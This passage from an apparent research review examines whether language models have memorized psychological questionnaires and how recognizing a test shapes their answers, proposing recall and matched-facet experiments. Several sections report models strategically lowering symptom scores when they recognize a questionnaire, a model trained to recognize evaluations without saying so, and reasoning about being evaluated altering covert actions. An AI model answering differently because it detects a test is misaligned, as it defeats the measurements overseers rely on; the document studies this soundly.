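The small number of Lithuanian speakers is a less certain explanation. *Shared Path* (2025), a study of memorization across 95 languages, found that languages with less training text tended to show more memorization, but only after accounting for similarities between languages. Models can evidently memorize a text in a small language if it appears often enough in the training data. There may be too few copies of these questionnaires for that to happen.

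Fame should matter for the same reason, but it is hard to measure. Han and colleagues used citations as a rough guide to how widely their four inventories had circulated, counting 12,560 for the Big Five Inventory, 7,087 for the PVQ-40, 4,226 for the MFQ and 3,369 for the SD-3. GPT-5's recall didn't follow this order. It was best on the Big Five Inventory but second best on the SD-3, which has the fewest citations. The Big Five Inventory's count is also for a paper about its ten-item version, while the models had to recite the 44-item version. Citations are probably a poor guide because most papers that cite a questionnaire don't reprint it.

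No one has separated the effects of language and fame for the workplace items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used English versions of all 68 in another part of the study. Asking for the three international questionnaires in English would show whether the models failed because of the language or because they hadn't memorized the items.

### Recall and human-like answers

The researchers compared each model's recall rate with its Psychometric Similarity Score to see whether memorization explained how well models imitated employees. The score is a weighted average of five comparisons between simulated and real employees: how often they chose each answer, how the items correlate, how reliable the attitude scale is, how strongly attitudes are linked to performance through engagement, and how groups such as managers and other staff differ. A perfect match scores 1. The best model scored 0.81, and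 the real answers of the 100 employees the models imitated scored 0.89.

The rank correlation between recall and similarity was −0.04, where 0 means the two orderings are unrelated. The six models with the most recall are scattered across the similarity ranking.

| Model | High recall | Similarity score | Similarity rank among 37 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.69% | 0.78 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.12% | 0.78 | 5 |
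| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3.12% | 0.75 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.12% | 0.70 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.12% | 0.64 | 30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.12% | 0.63 | 33 |

This correlation is very weak evidence about whether memorization makes answers more human-like, because recall hardly varied. Twenty-two models tie for the lowest recall, and the others probably recalled only one to three more items, some of which may be lucky matches. With so little variation, one would expect a correlation near zero even if memorization had a strong effect. With only 37 models, the usual margin of error is also wide, from about −0.36 to 0.29, and even a precise estimate would not show how a model that knew 80% of the items would behave.

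The low recall rates are better evidence. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reasonably conclude that a model that can reproduce at most three items is unlikely to owe its score to memorizing the Lithuanian wording. But the survey gave the models every item in full, so information about how people usually answer would have helped them more than memorized wording. The researchers acknowledge that models may have drawn on the English versions or on writing about them.

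They also measured how far the models' answers to each item were from the employees', with 0 meaning that both groups chose each option equally often. If familiarity with a questionnaire helped, the models should have done worst on the scale written for the thesis. They did no worse on it than on the Attitudes Toward Change scale, and better than on the two other international questionnaires. After adjusting for item length and reverse-keying, the gap was larger on both the IWPQ (by 0.07) and the UWES-17 (by 0.16) than on the thesis scale.

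The UWES-17 comparison is unreliable because that questionnaire has seven answer options and the others have five. The IWPQ comparison doesn't have this problem, and it is evidence against a large benefit from familiarity. However, the models were also told how much change each employee had experienced at work and how relevant that change was to the employee. This information could have helped the models with both questionnaires about change and hidden a smaller benefit from familiarity on the IWPQ.

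The language of the questionnaire did affect the answers. When 30 simulated employees answered in English instead of Lithuanian, the average answer to an item moved by 0.26 points, about five times as much as when the same model repeated the survey. Familiarity might be part of the reason, since models are more likely to have seen the international questionnaires in English, but a translated item can also differ slightly in meaning or tone. The English version of the thesis scale was probably new to the models, so if familiarity mattered, switching to English should change the answers to that scale less than the answers to the others. The paper doesn't report the change for each questionnaire.

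### Newer models and other languages

No other published study appears to have tested item recall in a language other than English, or in any language for models released since June 2026. Researchers continue to give questionnaires to new models without testing recall. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 inventories in Russian to 22 models, including GPT-5.5 and a newer model that they call GPT-6 Luna. They measured how stable the answers were and asked the models to explain them, but did not test whether the models could recite the items.

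In *GenPT*, the closest recent work, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied projective tests, in which people describe inkblots or ambiguous pictures instead of answering a questionnaire. They found signs that the classic versions were in models' training data, and they used image generators to make new ones. They also say that the Big Five Inventory is likely to be in the training data, but they didn't test whether models could recall its items.

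The Russian inventories would be a good place to start. They include the SD-3, which Han and colleagues tested in English, so giving both versions to the same models would isolate the effect of language. Adding the English BFI-44 would provide the missing positive control. These tests would be cheap, since Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė put the cost of their whole recall test, 4,810 prompts, at about $8.

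## Models that mention the test or its scoring unprompted

In recall tests, researchers ask a model for information about a questionnaire. A model can also reveal some of this information unprompted, by naming the questionnaire while filling it in or by noting in its reasoning trace that an item is reverse-keyed. These remarks arise in conditions closer to ordinary personality testing, but hardly anyone has counted them.

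The fullest reports of models mentioning a test or its scoring unprompted are in *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026), which put chatbots in the role of psychotherapy clients. The study first appeared in December 2025, and a July 2026 revision added several new experiments.

### Questionnaires for a chatbot in therapy

The researchers told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to act as therapy clients and asked them open questions from a list written for therapists. They also tried Claude, but it repeatedly declined the role. They then gave the other three models about 20 standard questionnaires, mostly on anxiety, depression and other symptoms, with a few on personality and empathy. They gave each questionnaire both one question per turn and all at once in a single prompt.

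The first version reports that seeing a whole questionnaire often led ChatGPT and Grok, but not Gemini, to recognize it and strategically report few symptoms. This could mean either that Gemini didn't recognize the questionnaires or that it recognized them and reported symptoms anyway. The revision states that Gemini often kept reporting symptoms after identifying the questionnaire. It also describes ChatGPT's and Grok's lower scores more cautiously, as consistent with recognition.

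Khadangi and colleagues don't report how often models identified a questionnaire in this part of the study, or what counted as identifying one, so the identifications are anecdotal. The scores can be compared, and the table shows two of the questionnaires. The GAD-7 is a seven-item anxiety screen scored from 0 to 21, with the mild, moderate and severe ranges starting at 5, 10 and 15. The Penn State Worry Questionnaire (PSWQ) has 16 items and is scored from 16 to 80.

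| Model and mode | GAD-7, one item per turn | GAD-7, whole | PSWQ, one item per turn | PSWQ, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 | 80 | 16 |
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 7 | 0 | 47 | 16 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 | 27 | 16 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 | 51 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 | 76 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 | 49 | 76 |

With extended thinking, ChatGPT scored 16 on the PSWQ in one format and 80 in the other, which shows that it was responding to what the items meant. Five of the 16 items are reverse-keyed, so a model that chose the lowest answer every time would score 11 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 36. To score 16, ChatGPT must have rejected every statement about worrying and fully endorsed every statement about not worrying, and a score of 80 requires the opposite answers.

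Gemini 3.0 Fast's GAD-7 score rose from mild to severe anxiety when it was given the whole questionnaire. The format affected it almost as much as it affected ChatGPT, but in the opposite direction. If recognizing the test caused both changes, recognition doesn't always lead to healthier answers.

The table gives only one score for each combination, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the test were repeated. The formats also differ less in what they reveal than they might seem to, because the questions followed one another in a conversation. A model answering the seventh GAD-7 item had already seen the other six. In contrast, Salecha and colleagues opened a new session for every batch, so their models never saw items from earlier batches.

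### Recognition in every session

One experiment in the revision suggests that presenting items one at a time doesn't prevent recognition. It used five chatbot versions (two of ChatGPT, two of Grok, and Gemini Flash) and four interview styles, with 25 sessions per style. After 13 open questions, the interviewer gave the GAD-7 item by item, then asked whether the model had recognized the last test and could name it. The researchers recorded the two answers separately. The models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions.

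The models recognized the test in reply to a direct question. It was also easy to recognize, because the interviewer used the questionnaire's published opening, about how often certain problems had bothered the respondent over the last two weeks, and its four standard answers. The models may not have identified the test until they were asked, after they had finished answering.

The scores nevertheless varied widely with the interview style. They averaged 13.1 after a warm, supportive interview and 14.0 after one modelled on cognitive therapy, in which the interviewer asked the model to restate each answer in a more balanced way. After a neutral interview the average was 0.04, or a single point across 25 sessions. In the fourth style, the interviewer invited the model to say so if describing itself as having feelings would be misleading. In one of those sessions the model declined every item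 but still named the test, and the other 24 sessions all scored 0.

Knowing the test clearly didn't determine the answers, but we can't rule out that it influenced them, because there was no comparison group of sessions without recognition. A model that knows the GAD-7 measures anxiety could use that knowledge to play an anxious client as easily as a calm one.

The experiment also suggests that a change in tone could have lowered ChatGPT's earlier scores, even if it recognized the test equally well in both formats. A complete questionnaire pasted into a conversation reads more like paperwork than therapy, and a change of tone was enough to lower the average GAD-7 score from 13 to almost 0. A researcher could separate the effects of tone and recognition by pasting in an equally long, unpublished questionnaire.

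*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found little difference between having models predict real people's questionnaire answers together and having them predict each item separately. Each model saw one person's answers to 20 Big Five items and filled in nine other questionnaires as that person. The researchers compared how strongly the scales correlated in the predictions and in the real data. Gemini 2.5 exaggerated the human correlations by a factor of 1.42 in both formats. But correlations don't change if every simulated person becomes calmer by the same amount, so this measure would miss a uniform shift like the one in ChatGPT's anxiety scores.

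### Looking for mentions in reasoning traces

A reasoning trace could show that a model recognizes an inventory before it answers. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often models taking a personality inventory use their traces to name the inventory, identify the trait an item measures, note reverse-keying or add up a score. The GLM-5.1 trace in which the model began listing items from a work performance questionnaire is a single example, and the prompt had already named the questionnaire and asked for an item.

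The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who collected reasoning traces from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GLM-4.5. Their prompt introduced the 20 items as descriptions of "your personality", followed by lines such as "You are the life of the party: Disagree". It didn't mention the Big Five or name its traits. Before predicting answers, the models typically condensed the ratings into a short portrait, such as someone sensitive, prone to worry and rather pessimistic. If a model used the word "neuroticism" in its trace, it would be naming a trait unprompted, but the researchers didn't count such cases. The task also differs from a self-report, because the model is interpreting someone else's answers.

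Counts exist for other kinds of test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, had a language model read the traces of Qwen3.5-27B and separately mark remarks that the question looked like a test question and remarks that someone was evaluating the model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 34.5% of traces contained the first kind of remark and none contained the second. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the figures were 0.5% and 14.0%.

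The same distinction would be useful for inventories. A model that writes "This is from the Big Five Inventory" is identifying the source of an item, while one that writes "they want to see whether I'm agreeable" is guessing the purpose of the test. A model could do either without the other, so a single figure for "test awareness" would not show which it had done.

### Coding a trace

Liu and colleagues used a second set of four models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to identify which Big Five items each prediction had relied on. Each model received the 20 items, the person's ratings and the full trace, and had to list the item numbers behind each prediction in a fixed format. The researchers turned each model's lists into a distribution of importance over the 20 items, then averaged the four distributions so that no single model would dominate the result.

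The resulting distributions were very similar across the models that had written the traces, with an average correlation of 0.93. The researchers also compared the distributions with the weights of a statistical model fitted to the real people's answers. The two agreed almost perfectly when items were grouped by trait (0.98), but only weakly item by item (0.21). The reasoning models seemed to identify which trait mattered for a prediction without distinguishing between the items that measured it.

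High agreement doesn't prove that the annotators were reading the traces closely. They could see the items and what the model was predicting, so they may have listed the items that ought to matter. Any capable model would pick items about mood swings as predictors of anxiety. Giving annotators a trace from a different person, or no trace, would show how much of the agreement comes from choosing items this way.

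Khadangi and colleagues used a stricter procedure to code themes in their therapy transcripts. Coders didn't know which condition a response came from and had to quote the words that justified each code. Fifteen worked examples showed them how to apply the codes. Requiring quotes would suit inventory traces particularly well, because readers could see whether the model wrote "BFI-44", "a personality test" or just "this is about being sociable", which would show only that it understood the sentence.

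Coders would also have to decide what counts as one trace. A model produces one trace if it answers the BFI-44 in a single response, and 44 if it answers item by item. If it names the inventory once, the rate is 100% in the first case and 2% in the second. Small samples also leave the rate uncertain, since even if none of 44 independent traces contains a mention, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

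### Borrowed words and silent recognition

Some mentions of the test only repeat the prompt. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models answered questionnaires as invented people and added an explanation of up to 100 words. The opening line of the prompt described the Big Five Inventory as "a personality questionnaire" but called the other inventory, a short version of Eysenck's personality questionnaire, only "a questionnaire". The word "personality" in an explanation would therefore be uninformative for the Big Five Inventory and slightly informative for the Eysenck questionnaire. Naming the Big Five would be informative for both, since neither opening line contained the name.

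Explanations that a model writes after answering are a poor substitute for a reasoning trace. Fedorinina and colleagues asked models to explain their answers to Russian questionnaires, including one or two cases where they had departed from the "obvious" option. There may have been no such cases, and a model can invent a reason for an answer it has already given. A prompt in the same study told the model it was a person taking a psychological questionnaire, so a model that mentions a psychological test in its explanation may only be repeating the prompt.

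A trace that doesn't mention the test is just as hard to interpret. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the models mentioned being evaluated unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the traces would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognizing tests.

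Donnelly and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. On MMLU it produced the symbol 99.7% of the time, but only 17% of its reasoning traces described the question as a test question. This shows that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, but not how often ordinary models do so, since they have no such training. The researchers also tried three kinds of methods that examine a model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

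### Testing whether a mention changes the answer

If a model writes "this is a Big Five item, and it's reverse-scored" and then gives a flattering answer, it might have given the same answer without the remark. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* found that models can choose answers to earn a requested score, but that doesn't show that they do so when nobody asks.

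Editing the trace would directly test whether mentioning the inventory affects the answer. A researcher would take traces that mention it, stop each one just before the answer, delete the mention and let the model continue. A second copy would keep the mention, and a third would replace it with a neutral sentence of the same length, in case any edit disturbs the answer. The researcher would also insert the mention into traces that lacked it. If the mention matters, removing it and adding it should shift the answers in opposite directions. Open-weight models suit this test best because the researcher can control the text they continue from.

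Experiments of this kind on other tests have given mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues cite one by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being evaluated changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

For an inventory, the researcher should compare the trait scores and also the gap between each trait's score on positively keyed items and its score on reverse-keyed ones. Meyer and colleagues calculated both sets of scores for each model, and Sühr and colleagues measured the gap as agree bias. If noticing that an item is reverse-keyed helps a model answer consistently, the gap should move toward 0 when the trace mentions the reverse-keying. If the model is using the key to look good, its scores for admired traits should rise as well.

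Deleting a model's remark about the test from its trace doesn't stop the model from recognizing the inventory, since it can still see the items. The edited traces would show how the remark itself affects the model's answers. To measure the effect of recognizing the inventory, the researcher would also need unfamiliar items for the same traits.

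## Public-domain and proprietary inventories: the IPIP and the NEO-PI-R

A researcher who needs personality items that a language model hasn't seen might consider the NEO-PI-R, whose publisher keeps the items out of circulation. The IPIP has free scales for the same traits, so the two can be compared. If restricting a test limits models' exposure to it, models should recall IPIP items better than NEO-PI-R items. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* included neither inventory, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested only workplace questionnaires, so neither study can show whether this is true.

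### Three legal positions

According to the IPIP's *Obtaining Permission* page, anyone may use the IPIP items, scales and inventories without conditions for any purpose, commercial or not.

The psychologist Oliver P. John holds the copyright to the BFI-44 and lets researchers use it free of charge for noncommercial work, according to *Measuring the Big Five Personality Factors*, a guide on the University of Oregon's website. John's laboratory offers the inventory online, and a handbook chapter reprints it with scoring instructions. The BFI-2, its successor, has similar terms. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* page carries a 2015 copyright notice and offers the items and scoring key for download.

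The NEO-PI-R, by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, is a commercial product with 240 items, plus three questions that check whether the answers are valid. Its publisher, PAR, treats test questions as trade secrets. Buyers must show that they are qualified and promise to follow ethical rules, including keeping the questions confidential. PAR's *Permissions & Licensing* page forbids reproducing test items, even in part, without written permission. The Australian supplier ACER lists online kits for the current edition at $1,550 and $2,085 on its *NEO Personality Inventory-3 (NEO-PI-3)* page.

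PAR and the University of Oregon guide disagree about how far the restriction binds researchers. PAR maintains that copying its tests can never be fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. The guide argues that noncommercial academic research deserves that protection, but warns that only a federal court could decide a particular case.

### Same traits, different wording

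Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, started the IPIP because of restrictions like PAR's. The IPIP's *Rationale* page says that personality assessment has advanced "at a dismally slow pace" and puts much of the blame on copyright, which prevents other scientists from improving the big commercial inventories.

According to the IPIP's *History of the International Personality Item Pool*, the first items were 1,311 short statements written in Dutch by a group at the University of Groningen. Goldberg and a German team helped to translate them, and the researchers kept the 914 that worked in Dutch, English and German. In spring 1994, about 850 people from the Eugene-Springfield area of Oregon answered 858 items in English. A technical report from the Oregon Research Institute (2008) lists the NEO-PI-R as the next survey these participants received.

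With both sets of answers, Goldberg could find IPIP items that correlated with a NEO-PI-R scale without borrowing its wording. In the IPIP's procedure, the researcher first correlates every item with every scale of the commercial inventory. An item that correlates 0.45 with one scale and 0.30 with another, for example, goes to the first. The researcher then selects the items with the strongest correlations for each scale, ideally half positive and half negative, drops near-duplicates, and replaces any "subtle" item that doesn't fit the scale's main theme. Finally, the researcher swaps out items that lower the scale's reliability.

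Without the subtle items, an IPIP scale may be more obvious than the NEO-PI-R scale it is meant to approximate, so a model might match IPIP items to traits more easily even if it has memorized neither inventory.

The IPIP scales closely but imperfectly match the NEO-PI-R scales they target. *A Comparison between the 5 Broad Domains in Costa and McCrae's NEO*, a page from the IPIP, reports correlations between the two from 0.69 for conscientiousness to 0.84 for neuroticism. It attributes these correlations to a 60-item IPIP version with 12 items per trait, but the reliabilities listed beside them are too high for scales that short, so some of the figures may belong to a longer version.

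When Goldberg presented the IPIP in 1996, commercial test authors raised two objections. The first concerned copyright, and the project replied that its scales measure similar traits but are not copies. The second was that job applicants might study the IPIP's scoring keys to cheat on the commercial tests. The project added a warning to its website that trying this would be foolish.

The second objection applies to language models too. A model that has learned the IPIP's version of a trait has also learned roughly what the NEO-PI-R measures, even if its training data contained no NEO-PI-R items. Keeping the wording secret may prevent a model from reciting the items, but the IPIP has already made much of their content public.

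### How items and keys get into training text

The IPIP's own pages are well suited for a model to learn from. On a page of scales modelled on the Jackson Personality Inventory, another commercial test, "Have a rich vocabulary" appears under the heading "+ keyed" and "Am not interested in abstract ideas" under "– keyed". These headings give the scoring direction in text, so it survives when software strips a page's formatting, unlike the bold type on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's BFI-44 page.

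Both of those items also belong to the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, where they count toward a different scale. The same wording can therefore reach a model several times with several trait labels. The IPIP also offers a workbook that links items from its pool of 3,320 to their scales. Thomas Tedone made it by scraping the website with a program, so other programs could collect the same information.

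Copies of the items spread well beyond the site. In *The International Personality Item Pool and the future of public-domain personality measures*, Goldberg, Johnson and colleagues (2006) counted more than 80 publications that used IPIP scales. The IPIP's later history counts more than 600 IPIP-related papers and translations into 40 languages. Any of those papers could reprint the items without permission. *The IPIP-NEO-60*, a file by Maples, Williamson and colleagues on the University of Georgia's website, gives the key in a compact form. For example, "E2: Gregariousness: 15, 16R" means that items 15 and 16 measure gregariousness and item 16 is reverse-keyed.

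Papers on language models also reprint the items, often with slight changes. Caron and Srivastava print all 50 items of the IPIP questionnaire with their traits, followed by a table of the item numbers that raise and lower each score. They inserted a gap for the answer, so the first item reads "I am {blank} the life of the party". If a model recited an item with that gap, their paper would be the likely source.

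The BFI-44's copyright hasn't prevented the same thing from happening to it. For example, the robotics paper *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict which robot behaviour a person would prefer, given a profile of that person. Its appendix has a table labelled BFI-44 with a trait for every item, an "(R)" beside the 16 reverse-keyed items and a scoring formula for each trait.

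The items in that table differ from the published English because participants answered a naturalized Chinese version, which the researchers translated into English for the paper. "Is a reliable worker" became "I am hardworking and responsible". "Is reserved" and "Tends to be quiet", two separate items in the original, became "I tend to be reserved and quiet" and "I tend to be quiet and reserved". The item numbers are also 14 too high, since the inventory starts at question 15 of a longer questionnaire. A model that memorized this table perfectly could reproduce the scoring key but would fail a test of verbatim recall and misnumber every item.

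### Do NEO-PI-R items circulate anyway?

PAR's policies suggest how test items might become public. PAR objects to people reselling test materials on eBay and Amazon without checking the buyer's qualifications. It tells clinics to destroy paper forms after scanning them and wants courts to seal any record that reveals an item. It also considers requests to reproduce its publications, so a paper could legally print some items.

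None of this is evidence that the items are in training data. The text of a second-hand test booklet gets there only if someone scans or types it and a developer trains on a collection that includes the copy. PAR would have reason to write such rules even if leaks were rare.

Searching training data for the items would provide far better evidence. Some developers publish the text they train on, and a researcher with a legitimate copy of the NEO-PI-R could look for its items there. Single items would make poor search terms for either inventory, since a phrase like the IPIP's "Pay attention to details" must also appear in many job advertisements. Two or three consecutive items, or an item beside its trait label, would almost certainly come from a copy of the questionnaire. The number of matches would still be only a rough guide to models whose developers keep their training data private.

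### Fame is not ownership

Han and colleagues had no such counts and relied on citations, which did not predict well what GPT-5 could recite. Their citation ranking also can't show the effect of ownership, because all four inventories are free for noncommercial research.

Citations would be even more misleading for the NEO-PI-R, because papers can spread its name, trait descriptions and findings without its items. A model could learn a great deal about the inventory this way without learning any of its wording. For example, the definitions that Han and colleagues used for the BFI-44 include the names of NEO-PI-R facets (the narrower traits within each of the Big Five), such as "angry hostility" and "excitement-seeking".

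### Why a simple recall test would mislead

If a model asked to recite both inventories produced many IPIP items and few from the NEO-PI-R, the restriction might have kept the NEO-PI-R out of its training data, or the model might have declined to reproduce a commercial test it had memorized. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most requests for the BFI-44, even though that inventory is free for research. If a model refuses more often when it associates a test with a publisher, its refusals will make it appear to have memorized less of the NEO-PI-R than it has, with little effect on its IPIP results.

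The opposite result could also be wrong, because a model might answer a request for a NEO-PI-R item with one from the IPIP. The two names often occur together, and some IPIP versions have "NEO" in their titles. According to the University of Oregon guide, NEO-PI-R items are full sentences while IPIP items are short phrases, which could help a grader tell them apart. But a model can easily turn "Pay attention to details" into "I pay attention to details", so the grader would have to compare each reply with both inventories.

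A reply can also resemble a NEO-PI-R item without coming from either inventory. For *Razumijevanje umjetne inteligencije*, a Croatian study of attitudes to AI, Jakob and Nikolić asked ChatGPT in March 2023 to write a new 30-item Big Five questionnaire with a scoring key. Among 423 people who answered both that questionnaire and 30 IPIP items, scores on matching traits had moderate to high correlations. A model that can write usable items will sometimes produce one similar to a published item. Because embedding similarity is high for paraphrases, using it to detect recall would misclassify some of these items. It would be particularly unreliable here because Goldberg chose the IPIP items for their close relation to the NEO-PI-R scales.

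### A matched-facet design

A fairer experiment would compare the inventories one facet at a time. The NEO-PI-R divides each of the Big Five into six facets and measures each of the 30 facets with eight items. The longest IPIP version has 300 items, or ten per facet. A researcher could take four items per facet from each inventory, for a total of 240.

The items should match in keying direction as well as in facet. The 60-item IPIP version would be a bad choice because only one of its 12 extraversion items is reverse-keyed, compared with 19 of 48 in the NEO-PI-R. The 300-item version has more items to choose from.

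Matching item length is harder, since the IPIP uses phrases and the NEO-PI-R uses sentences. The researcher could instead measure the effect of this difference with newly written items, as in the control for the keyword test. For each facet, a psychologist would write four phrases in the style of the IPIP and four sentences in the style of the NEO-PI-R.

In the main task, the model would see an item in its original wording among three rewrites with the same meaning and length, and pick the original. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The model would have less reason to refuse because it doesn't have to reproduce the item, and knowing only the item's meaning wouldn't help because all four options share it. The new items would go through the same procedure, with the psychologist's first version as the original, to show how often a model can spot an original by its style alone.

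The table gives invented results to show the calculation.

| Style | Published items | New items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIP (phrases) | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| NEO-PI-R (sentences) | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The model scores only 20 points higher on the published IPIP items than on the published NEO-PI-R items. But it also picks out half of the new sentences written in the NEO-PI-R's style, which it has never seen, so most of its success with the NEO-PI-R comes from recognizing the style. Subtracting the scores for new items leaves 50 points for the IPIP and 10 for the NEO-PI-R, a difference of 40. The researcher would calculate this difference for each of the 30 facets and average the results. The separate results would also show whether a few facets were responsible for the whole gap.

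With open-weight models, the researcher could skip the question and read off the probabilities that the model assigns to each version:

score = log P(original) − average of log P(rewrites)

A positive score means the model assigns a higher probability to the original wording than to the alternatives. Refusals can't affect this measure because the model never writes a reply. The new items are still necessary, since an original may get a positive score simply because it is better English than its rewrites.

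Recitation would remain useful as a second task. The researcher would ask for the items that measure a named facet, which avoids the problem of item numbers, and compare every reply with all the items in both inventories. If a model gave an IPIP item when asked for the NEO-PI-R, that would count as knowledge of the IPIP. Refusals would be counted separately, and the choice task would help to interpret them. If a model declined to recite a facet's items but picked out their original wording nine times out of ten, its refusal would not be due to a lack of knowledge.

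PAR's rules would require the researcher to get its written permission. Sending the items to a company's chatbot would also put them on that company's servers, where they might end up in training data, so the choice task should run on open-weight models on the researcher's own computers. Commercial models could still be tested on recitation, because the prompts would contain only the facet names and the researcher could score the replies privately.

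Comparing the IPIP with the NEO-PI-R could show that models recognize and reproduce IPIP items better, but not that ownership is the reason, because the two inventories also differ in age, length and popularity. The IPIP has scales modelled on many other commercial tests, including the Jackson inventory, so researchers could repeat the experiment with those pairs. If models do worse on the commercial items in nearly every pair, whether the test is famous or obscure, restricted access is the most likely explanation. If the gap disappears for the famous tests, their items have probably leaked.
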